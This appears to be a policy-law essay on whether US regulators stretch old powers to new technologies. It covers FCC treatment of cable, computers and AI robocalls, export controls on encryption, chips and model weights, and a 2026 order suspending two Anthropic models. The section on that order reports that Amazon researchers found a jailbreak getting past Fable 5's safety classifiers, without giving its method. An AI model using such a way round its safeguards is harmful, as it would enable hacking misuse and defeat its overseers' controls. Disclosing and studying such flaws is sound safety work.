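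While serving at the FCC, Loevinger objected to the cable policy in published opinions and in testimony to the House Commerce Committee. In 1968 Time magazine quoted his warning to a congressional committee that the FCC might be "so busy trying to repress yesterday's technological advances" that newer ones would replace them before it finished. The article does not name the technology, but he probably meant cable. It also quotes Newton Minow, by then out of office, remembering the FCC as a world of "private pressures and tools unsuited to the work".

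The same article reported critics' view that the FCC had become "a popsy of the industry". As an example, it said that in 1963 the FCC proposed making the broadcasters' voluntary limits on advertising binding, then dropped the proposal when a House committee began to complain. The example does not clearly support the charge, because the FCC may have been yielding to elected politicians rather than to the industry.

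Loevinger had answered this sort of broad attack in *What's Wrong with the FCC?* that January. He pointed out that complaints about bad television were mostly irrelevant, because the Communications Act forbids the FCC to censor programmes. He also wrote that its staff handled nearly a million applications a year, investigated tens of thousands of cases of radio interference, and kept aerials out of the way of aeroplanes. Loevinger thought that ill-informed attacks distracted the agency from this work. His list tempers his own joke, because most of what an agency does with its powers is routine and uncontroversial. But he also wrote that the FCC had not held back the growth of communications, which is hard to accept about cable in 1968.

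### Why the FCC left computers alone

Loevinger's list of worthwhile projects included an inquiry into computers. The inquiry grew out of a dispute over Bunker-Ramo, a company that sent stock prices to brokers over leased lines. When Bunker-Ramo wanted to let brokers message each other through its terminals, the established carriers refused to provide lines for the new service, which would have competed with their own. In November 1966 the FCC opened an inquiry into whether it should regulate computer services that used the telephone network, and whether telephone companies should be allowed to sell them.

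The FCC had a respectable case for regulating data processing. Data travelling between a terminal and a distant computer was communication by wire, and the *Southwestern Cable* ruling came during the FCC's inquiry. Yet in 1971 the FCC decided not to regulate data processing. Many companies sold it and others could easily enter the market, so there was no monopoly to regulate.

The FCC did worry that telephone companies might overcharge telephone customers to subsidise a computing business, or give that business better lines than its rivals got. It therefore required the larger carriers to sell data processing only through separate companies with their own accounts, staff and equipment. In 1973 an appeals court upheld most of these rules but struck down the parts that regulated the computing companies themselves. The judges held that the FCC could protect telephone service but had no general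 power over data processing.

Officials then had to decide which services counted as data processing. Under the 1971 decision, a mixed service was unregulated if its main purpose was computing and messages were incidental. An airline booking system that let agents exchange notes would have been unregulated, while a message service that used a computer to store and route telegrams would have been regulated. The test soon became hard to apply because the same machines did both jobs. In 1976 AT&T offered customers a terminal that could store and edit text, and IBM argued that this was data processing. FCC staff rejected AT&T's terms for the terminal, but the commissioners overruled the staff.

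In 1980 the FCC replaced the test with one based on what happens to the customer's information. A "basic" service moves information from one place to another without changing it. An "enhanced" service also, for example, alters the content or lets the customer interact with stored information. The FCC continued to regulate telephone companies' basic services but left all enhanced services unregulated, although AT&T still had to sell them through a separate company. Congress wrote a similar distinction into the Communications Act in 1996. It defined an "information service" as the offering of a capability for, among other things, "generating" and "transforming" information via telecommunications, which describes a chatbot fairly well.

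The FCC's restraint toward computers lasted, which makes it much better evidence against Loevinger's law than its 1959 refusal to regulate cable. The agency began the computer inquiry itself, spent years on the subject, and ended up using its powers mainly on companies it already regulated. In 1980 it maintained that enhanced services fell within its general jurisdiction but chose not to regulate them.

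A less flattering explanation, based on Stigler's theory, is that the computer industry wanted to stay unregulated and got its way. But the telephone companies, which the FCC had supervised for decades, did not get everything they wanted. There was also a simpler difference between the two technologies, since cable threatened stations whose survival the FCC considered its responsibility, while computers let telephone companies rent out more lines.

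### Cloned voices and political advertisements

The FCC's first important decision on generative AI applied the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 to AI-generated voices. The Act requires callers to get consent before calling a mobile phone with "an artificial or prerecorded voice", except in emergencies or when the FCC exempts the call. The FCC began an inquiry into AI and unwanted calls in November 2023. Two months later, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call that imitated President Biden's voice. According to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026), the call suggested that they skip the primary and "save" their votes for the general election. In February 2024 the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are artificial voices under the Act.

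The FCC did this on its own initiative and almost certainly lawfully, since a computer's imitation of a person is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word. The consent rule suits unwanted calls, and people who receive illegal ones can sue for $500 a call. It is less suited to fraud, because fraudsters are unlikely to ask for consent. When the FCC fined the consultant behind the New Hampshire call $6 million, it relied on a different law, which prohibits falsifying the number a call comes from. In August 2024 it also proposed requiring callers to disclose the use of AI on every AI-generated call, as reported in The Verge's *The FCC proposes requiring robocallers to disclose when they're using AI*.

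More recently, the FCC has faced pressure to loosen the rule. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) describes a petition that Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, filed on 31 August 2026. The group asked the FCC to let political callers use AI or recorded voices in calls to mobile phones without consent, up to three times in 30 days and with a way to opt out. It argued that political speech deserves treatment at least as favourable as the FCC already gives calls about parcel deliveries. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the three commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". The petition was still pending on 20 October, two weeks before the midterm elections.

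The FCC had a weaker legal basis for its plan on political advertising. In May 2024 its chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, proposed requiring disclosure of any AI-generated content in political advertisements on television and radio. The FCC voted three to two that July to seek comment, with Brendan Carr, then a Republican commissioner, among the dissenters. The FCC can require stations to say who paid for an advertisement, but its power to make them say how it was made is less clear.

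The tool also covered too little, because the rule would not have applied to streaming platforms, as Del Valle noted in *Political ads could require AI-generated content disclosures soon*. The same advertisement would have carried a warning on a local station but not online, where viewers might reasonably have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the advertisement was genuine. The FCC had not adopted the proposal when Rosenworcel left in January 2025 and Carr took over as chairman.

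### The December 2025 executive order

Under Carr the FCC began to consider another extension of its powers, to stop states from regulating AI. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked the FCC to evaluate whether state AI rules interfered with its work under the Communications Act. The next day Carr told reporters "it's possible" that the FCC could override such laws under its existing authority, according to PYMNTS's *FCC Signals Possible Preemption of State AI Laws, Citing Communications Act Authority* (2025). In September the FCC included a question about state AI laws in a much broader inquiry into obstacles to building wired networks.

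Trump made the assignment more formal on 11 December 2025 with Executive Order 14365, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order complains of "50 discordant" sets of state rules and calls for one "minimally burdensome" national standard. Until Congress passes one, it gives several parts of the government something to do:

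- The attorney general must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States on the list lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, as far as the law allows.
- The FCC's chairman must open a proceeding on whether to adopt a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
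- The Federal Trade Commission must explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state law.
- White House advisers must draft a bill for Congress, which may not override state laws on child safety or on a state's own use of AI, among other subjects.

The FCC's part therefore counts as directed use, although Carr had shown interest beforehand. He told senators that month that the FCC would open the proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes", as FedScoop reported.

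A disclosure standard would do little about the harm the order describes. The order's main example is a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which Trump said might force AI models to produce false results. A federal rule about what developers must report would conflict with state reporting rules, but a state could still forbid discrimination. The order is also slightly inconsistent, since it tells the Commerce Department to look for state laws that unconstitutionally compel AI companies to disclose information, and then tells the FCC to consider compelling disclosure nationally.

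The FCC seems not to have opened the proceeding. The FCC's 90 days start only when the Commerce Department publishes its list, which Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) described as still to come. On 29 November 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reviewed a year of federal attempts to override state AI laws. It covered the order, a White House proposal for legislation and the trade commission's draft statement, but mentioned no FCC proceeding. A trade publication that follows the FCC would be unlikely to leave one out, though a single article doesn't prove that none exists.

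Other parts of the campaign have moved faster. The Justice Department joined Elon Musk's company xAI in suing over the Colorado law, and in May 2026 Colorado replaced it with a weaker one before any court had ruled. But Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found that states were regulating AI more than before despite Trump's order, with narrower bills on subjects such as chatbots for children. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would override some state rules for AI developers, but one of its two sponsors now wants to let stricter state laws stand.

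### Whether the Communications Act reaches AI developers

An executive order cannot give the FCC a power that Congress has not given it. Trump's order reflects this limit by requiring officials to act "consistent with applicable law", and the law firm ZwillGen expects any attempt to override state law to depend on the statute that gives the agency its authority.

Companies that want the FCC to act rely mainly on section 253 of the Communications Act, as PYMNTS reported. It lets the FCC override state and local laws that prevent a company from providing a telecommunications service. Section 253 could plausibly apply if a state banned telephone companies from using AI to route calls, but it is much harder to apply to a law about AI in hiring or rent-setting. In December 2025, 23 attorneys general told the FCC that none of their states' AI laws was "remotely related" to restricting telecommunications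 networks, according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down*. The privacy group EPIC (2026) argued more broadly that Congress never gave the FCC authority to override state AI rules.

The other possible route is the ancillary power from the cable cases. Most people use AI models over the internet, so their questions and the answers travel by wire. But courts have narrowed that power since 1979. In 2005 an appeals court stopped the FCC from requiring television sets to block the copying of digital broadcasts, because the rule governed what a set did after the transmission had ended. By the same reasoning, training or testing a model is not part of any transmission. In *Comcast v. FCC* (2010), the same court held that the FCC must tie an ancillary rule to a specific duty Congress has given it. For cable, that duty was regulating broadcasting. It is difficult to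 name a duty that requires the FCC to collect safety reports from AI companies.

The FCC's past restraint on computers makes this even harder. A chatbot fits the 1996 definition of an information service, which Congress kept separate from the telephone-style services that the FCC may regulate heavily. In January 2025 another appeals court, applying *Loper Bright*, held that even internet access is an information service. And when the FCC repealed its own rules on internet access and tried to stop states from writing theirs, a court ruled in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) that the agency could not override state law in an area where it had no authority to regulate.

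A national disclosure standard for AI developers would therefore probably overextend the FCC's legal authority, unless Congress changes the statute. The FCC could still adopt one and leave companies and states to argue over it in court for years, as it did with cable. It has not tried so far, apparently because its legal basis is weak, it is waiting for the Commerce Department, or it lacks enthusiasm.

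## Export controls: from encryption to chips, model weights and remote computing

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, has a much stronger legal position than the FCC. Its governing statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, covers a huge range of goods, software and technical knowledge. The Act also exempts the bureau from the usual duty to consult the public before making a rule and removes most of the usual grounds for suing over one. Because the bureau faces so little outside resistance, it is a good place to look for Loevinger's law at work.

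### How the controls work

The bureau deals mainly with "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, while the State Department licenses exports of weapons. An exporter first looks the item up on a control list, where each entry has a code and the reasons for controlling it, and then checks the destination. The same machine tool may need no licence for Canada but need one for China, and the bureau will probably refuse to grant it.

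End-use controls depend on what the buyer will do with the item. They can apply to something as ordinary as a pump if the exporter knows it is going to a chemical weapons plant. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that the item will be used that way, so exporters can't protect themselves by not asking. End-use controls are the easiest part of the system to stretch because officials can respond to a new danger by naming a new forbidden use, without adding anything to the list of controlled items.

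The controls also apply after an item leaves the United States. Sending it on to another country (a "re-export") or changing its user or use within one foreign country (an "in-country transfer") may require a US licence. The bureau claims authority over many foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, which is how it controls Nvidia's AI chips even though a Taiwanese company makes them.

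### Encryption as a munition

Encryption was the first software to cause serious trouble for this system. During the Cold War its main users were armies, spies and diplomats, and the State Department kept it on the Munitions List along with missiles and tanks. By the early 1990s anyone with a personal computer could use it to protect email or credit card numbers, but it stayed on the list. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, wanted to keep it listed.

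Software companies could usually get permission to export a product only if it used short keys, typically of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student using borrowed computers took eight days to search through them and read a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's web browser. The American version used 128-bit keys, which would have taken about 3 × 10²⁶ times as long to search.

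Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him the program was a munition and he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that the requirement violated his First Amendment right to free speech. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, sued the next year because he wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials later told Junger that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code, but would need a licence to send the same code abroad electronically.

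In November 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. Companies could now export 56-bit products if they promised to develop systems that let police recover keys. In his order, Clinton justified the control by what encryption software does, regardless of any information it conveys, which looks like a response to the free-speech lawsuits.

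In May 1999 two of three appeals judges sided with Bernstein. They held that programmers express scientific ideas in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. They also objected that officials could block publication without clear criteria, a firm deadline or court review. The appeals court withdrew the decision so a larger panel could rehear the case, but in January 2000 the government dropped most of the restrictions. Companies could sell retail encryption of any strength to most foreign customers after a single technical review, and anyone could post source code publicly after notifying the government. That April another appeals court held in Junger's case that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent the case back to a lower court to consider the new rules.

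So the courts never finally struck down the export control on encryption, and foreign supply probably did more than the lawsuits to defeat it. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999, so American companies were losing sales while foreigners could still get encryption elsewhere. Supporters of the email program PGP also exported its source code as printed books and scanned them back into computers in Europe. By 1999 a majority of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to relax the rules, and the lawsuits added to the pressure.

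The government kept the control for most of a decade after it was plainly a poor fit, which supports Loevinger's law. Officials did have a reason to keep it. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, so weak defaults made foreign messages easier to read. In 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using the old export-grade keys.

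### Whether model weights are speech

Model weights are also files that anyone can copy, so requiring a licence to export them raises Bernstein's question again. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections.

The encryption cases give some support to both sides. Researchers publish weights so that others can study and modify them, much as Junger wanted to share programs with his students. But the judges who sided with Bernstein stressed that people can read source code, and declined to rule on the machine-readable form of a program. Weights are even harder to read, since they are billions of numbers whose meaning even their developers mostly don't know. The court in Junger's case also accepted that the government may regulate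 code for what it does if it has a strong enough reason.

Vagle's advice is sensible because the safeguards would place little burden on the government. A licensing office can publish its criteria, decide by a deadline and let applicants go to court, although the bureau's present statute makes court review difficult. The free-speech claim would be much stronger against a ban on publishing weights than against a ban on selling them privately to one foreign buyer.

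### Chips and the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security started with an October 2022 rule covering advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The aim was to slow China's development of military technology and AI. Three weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the United States needed as large a lead as possible in such technologies, so the rule evidently reflected White House policy and was not an idea the bureau pressed on its superiors.

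The 2022 rule applied to chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by designing chips for China with slower connections. A year later the bureau dropped connection speed from its test, and it made further revisions in 2024. Mashaw had described this cycle in 1979.

The most ambitious of these controls came a week before Biden left office. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and the weights of some AI models. Close allies got generous exceptions. Most other countries faced limits on how many chips they could import, and China and other countries under a US arms embargo could expect refusals.

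The rule covered weights only if the developer kept them private and had used more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model. That much computation would take 30,000 Nvidia H100s, a leading chip in 2023, a little over three months at 40 per cent of their top speed. Leaving out published weights avoided the hardest free-speech problem, and a licensing requirement could not have removed those files from the internet anyway.

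The control on weights had a sensible purpose, because a country that obtains a model's weights no longer needs the chips used to train it. But it also illustrates Kaplan's point that a tool shapes how people describe a problem. Under the rule, the bureau treated a powerful model as dangerous when it crossed a border. A company could still release the same model to everyone in the United States through a website without the bureau asking whether it was safe.

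Chip and AI executives argued that the AI diffusion rule would hold back development, and European Union officials feared losing access to chips, as Morrison Foerster reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the main requirements. On 13 May the Commerce Department, now under President Trump, announced in a press release that it would rescind and replace the rule. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren later asked the head of Congress's audit office to determine whether the press release was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress.

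The Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. When the bureau formally removed it in November 2026, it wrote that the rule "has never been enforced". It also removed the entry for model weights from the control list. Industry and foreign governments had objected, but a change of president stopped this extension before any court had ruled on it.

When the bureau announced in May 2025 that it would drop the worldwide licence, it also issued guidance that used its end-use controls to cover what happened inside data centres. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, supplying chips could require a licence if the supplier knew that someone would use them to train an AI model for purposes such as weapons of mass destruction.

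### The November 2026 rule

The replacement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), came into force on 19 November 2026. It is an "interim final" rule, which means that the bureau put it into effect first and will consider public comments afterwards. A footnote explains that the rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" under an executive order called *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is therefore an advanced AI chip, and the name does not imply that anyone has built a machine more intelligent than people.

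The rule targets companies that rent chips they are not allowed to buy. A Chinese company needs a US licence to have the most advanced Nvidia chips delivered to Shanghai, but until November it could generally rent the same chips in Malaysia and use them over the internet.

An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies from Macau or from countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the subsidiary operates in Singapore. The bureau will judge applications case by case.

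The threshold for "significant" is a combined chip score of 12,000,000, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The bureau scores a chip by multiplying the trillions of operations it can do each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, and about 760 of them would reach the threshold. Fewer of the newer, faster chips would be enough. An operator must add together the scores of data centres that it has networked to work as one, so splitting a cluster between two buildings does not avoid the licence.

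The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The bureau excluded these systems because, in its view, they do not pose the same threat to national security.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the bureau considers the risk of diversion from those countries unacceptable. Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports.

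Suppose a Malaysian company orders 2,000 H100s and plans to rent half of them to a Chinese software company. The supplier needs a licence both because the chips are going to Malaysia and because of the Chinese customer. If an American cloud company places the same order, only the second reason applies. Without the Chinese customer, the American company's order needs no licence, while the Malaysian company still needs one for every shipment.

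### How a law about shipping reaches rented computing

The Export Control Reform Act gives the bureau power over exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. But when a company in Beijing rents a computer in Malaysia, the chip stays in Malaysia and only data crosses the border.

For years the bureau concluded from this that renting out computing power was not an export. *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) describes three advisory opinions. In 2009 the bureau decided that a company providing computing power is not the exporter of what its customer produces with it. In 2011 it decided that cloud companies did not need licences for foreign technicians who could see customers' controlled data. In 2014 it decided that letting people use software over the internet, without downloading it, is not an export. The 2014 opinion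 also matters for the export order that the department sent Anthropic in June 2026 on two hosted models.

These opinions are good evidence against Loevinger's law. The bureau had a plausible argument for regulating a fast-growing new industry, and its statute made lawsuits difficult, but it read its own powers narrowly and let cloud computing grow.

The November rule mostly avoids contradicting the opinions by regulating rentals indirectly. The bureau requires a licence for delivering the chip, which is plainly an export or re-export, but not for the rental itself. Whether the delivery needs a licence depends on who will rent the chip afterwards. This is an ordinary end-use control, like the one on the pump for the chemical weapons plant.

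The bureau needs a bolder argument for chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts selling significant computing power to Chinese companies after its chips arrive, the rule requires a licence for that change. The bureau has a textual basis for this, because the statute defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country. Still, an ordinary reader would not expect "transfer" to cover a chip that stays in place.

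The demand on existing business is harder to justify. A data centre that was already serving Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". Its use of the chips hasn't changed, so it is unclear what transfer the licence would cover. The bureau seems to rely on the data centre's need for new chips to make it apply. Mashaw described this sort of threat in 1979. Morrison Foerster also call some of the bureau's claims about whether earlier deployments were legal "contestable".

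### The power Congress was considering

Congress had spent two years considering an explicit power over remote access. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. In January 2026 the House passed a new version by 369 votes to 22. The bill would add "remote access" alongside exports and transfers throughout the 2018 statute. The Senate had still not acted on it that June, when its House sponsor, Mike Lawler, filed an amendment with the House Rules Committee to attach it to a larger bill (*Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

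Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act repeatedly told Congress that existing law was inadequate. In the debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Lawler said that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". Michael Baumgartner gave the example of a Chinese firm renting a cluster of controlled chips in an overseas data centre, and said the bill would let the Commerce Department require a licence. Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version, went further than Lawler and said that the bureau had "no authority" to require one. Ten months after the debate, the department imposed almost exactly that requirement under existing law.

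A company challenging the rule would quote these speeches and invoke the major questions doctrine from *West Virginia v. EPA*. But the Senate had not rejected the bill, and legislators can be wrong about what an earlier Congress enacted. The bill is also much broader than the rule. It would let the bureau regulate the access itself, including access to chips inside the United States and to other controlled technology. The rule's main requirement applies to deliveries, so it can stand without that power.

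A challenge based on the agency's changed interpretation would be more promising. Since *Loper Bright*, an agency's reading of its statute can persuade judges but not bind them, and it carries less weight if it has changed. The bureau maintained its view of cloud computing for 17 years. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the November rule "materially narrows" the room that the old opinions left, without entirely overturning them. A court would probably uphold the licence requirement for new deliveries, could go either way on later changes of use, and would have most doubt about services that were already running. The question may never reach a court, because the 2018 statute leaves companies few ways to sue and most want to stay on good terms with the office that grants their licences.

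### A "logical extension"

The bureau calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". This sounds much like Loevinger's joke and Mashaw's story about trucks and aeroplanes. The description is also legally useful, because extending an old power seems to need less authority from Congress than creating a new one.

The argument is stronger than it sounds, because the existing controls rest on a judgement that Chinese companies could use large amounts of computing power to develop weapons and conduct cyber-espionage. A rented chip does the same calculations as an owned one, so the judgement applies equally to both. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, made the same point in the January debate: "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". The bureau also names specific harms, including cyberattacks and disinformation, so its case rests on more than the convenience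 of extending an existing power.

This logic depends, though, on the original control on chip sales being right, and the government has been relaxing that control. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to get licences to sell certain chips to China, on conditions that included preventing unauthorised remote access. Officials could defend both decisions by saying they want to choose which chips China gets and who uses them. But the case for controlling rentals weakens as more chips go on sale.

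### Whether the tool fits

Supporters of tighter rules have some evidence that the gap was large. The research group IAPS, in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, estimated that rented chips could raise China's access to computing power by at least 60 per cent in 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) cites a review of thousands of the Chinese military's AI-related contracts, in which nearly three quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies with no state ownership ties. If that is right, a rule limited to known military suppliers would miss most of them, which is a reason to consider where a company is headquartered instead. Both groups were arguing for the bill, but their evidence makes it hard to dismiss the gap as an excuse for more regulation.

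The 760-chip threshold fits the problem less neatly. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to do the 10²⁶ operations that the Diffusion Rule used as its threshold for weights. The licence will therefore affect many companies that are nowhere near training a frontier model. A lower threshold makes evasion harder, and the bureau also wants to limit the running of advanced models. But running a model is easy to split between data centres, because each user's question can be handled separately. A Chinese company could rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centres and serve its customers well enough. Training a large model that way would be much harder, so the threshold suits training better than use.

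The exemption for recommender systems will be hard to police. Alibaba runs online shops and trains the Qwen AI models, and it can use the same chips for both. A data centre operator renting to such a company would have to find out what its customer's programs were doing, which few customers would welcome. Latham & Watkins advise cloud companies preparing for controls on remote access to consider location checks, stricter identity management and logs of who uses what. These measures cost money and reduce privacy for customers who have nothing to do with China.

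The rule also does not appear to apply to chips in the United States, since delivering a chip from California to Virginia is not an export. A Chinese company that loses access to rented computers in Malaysia might still rent some in Virginia. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would address part of this gap by letting American cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

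American cloud companies benefit from their exemption in the five added countries, where local competitors will have to wait for licences. The exemption could be a sign of capture, but it also has an ordinary reason, since the US government can inspect and punish an American parent company more easily than a foreign one. The benefit alone would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for showing capture.

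On balance, the rule partly closes a real gap but places a considerable burden on companies that pose little danger. It is not a practical over-extension like keeping encryption on the Munitions List, because advanced chips are physical objects that few factories can make, while encryption code could be scanned from a book.

### Who wanted the rule

The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy and security staff. Agencies rarely announce that someone else wrote their rule, though they often mention consulting others.

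Taken at face value, this makes the rule a case of directed use. It could even suggest that the bureau was reluctant, as Wilson's autonomy theory would predict of officials who had to run a difficult new licensing system they had not designed. But the announcement does not show who first proposed the idea, and the bureau had been promising a replacement for the Diffusion Rule since May 2025. There was also political pressure. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, the former chief executive of Nvidia.

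Meanwhile, the bureau has been slow to use a power it undoubtedly has. In 2022 Congress let it control the services that Americans provide to foreign non-military intelligence and security agencies. The bureau asked for public comments on a rule to do this in 2024. Senator Ron Wyden and other lawmakers have since written to the Trump administration asking it to finish the rule.

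## The June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before it could give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic switched off both models for everybody that night. The Commerce Department was in effect treating use of the models over the internet as an export. Its Bureau of Industry and Security mostly avoided making that claim about computers in its rule that November.

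### From release to shutdown in four days

Anthropic had released the models on Tuesday 9 June. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are versions of the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human specialists. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, for finding weaknesses in their own systems. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with "classifiers", smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking.

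Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable that week and found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic about it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

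Accounts differ on how much chance Anthropic had to respond on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw the new model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, and would not explain the threat. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that officials had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt they had "proof". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, later said that Amodei had refused to fix or remove the model and that the administration had acted reluctantly.

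Lutnick's letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But he gave no details of what had alarmed officials, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off all users, including Americans.

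### How access returned

After two weeks of talks, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff, and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. In his letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he credited the company with "significant progress" and noted its promise to work with the government on future releases. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Fable became publicly available again the next day.

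By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

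### A licence requirement for one company

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the bureau privately tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement takes effect immediately. Exporters normally learn from published rules whether they need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has fairly regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before it published a broader rule.

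Lutnick's letter covered every foreigner in the world and named no suspicious buyer. A private letter makes sense if officials have just learned that a buyer works for a foreign weapons programme, because a public rule would take longer and might warn the buyer.

He cited two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. One lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for seeing such a risk, but finds no precedent for using this power to restrict people from every other country as well. The government could answer that a licence requirement limited to China would be easy to avoid, because a Chinese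 agent can open an account in Toronto.

The other power lets the department set interim controls on "emerging" technologies that are essential to national security. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had first consulted other agencies and notified the public, as they believed the statute required (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). His answer is reasonable for the letters, but it does not settle what the law on emerging technologies requires.

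### Deemed exports

The order covered foreigners inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". Suppose an American company shows controlled design drawings to a Brazilian engineer at its office in Texas. The drawings never leave Texas, but the engineer could take the knowledge home, so the bureau treats the disclosure as an export to Brazil. An engineer on a temporary work visa counts as a foreign person, but a US citizen or permanent resident does not.

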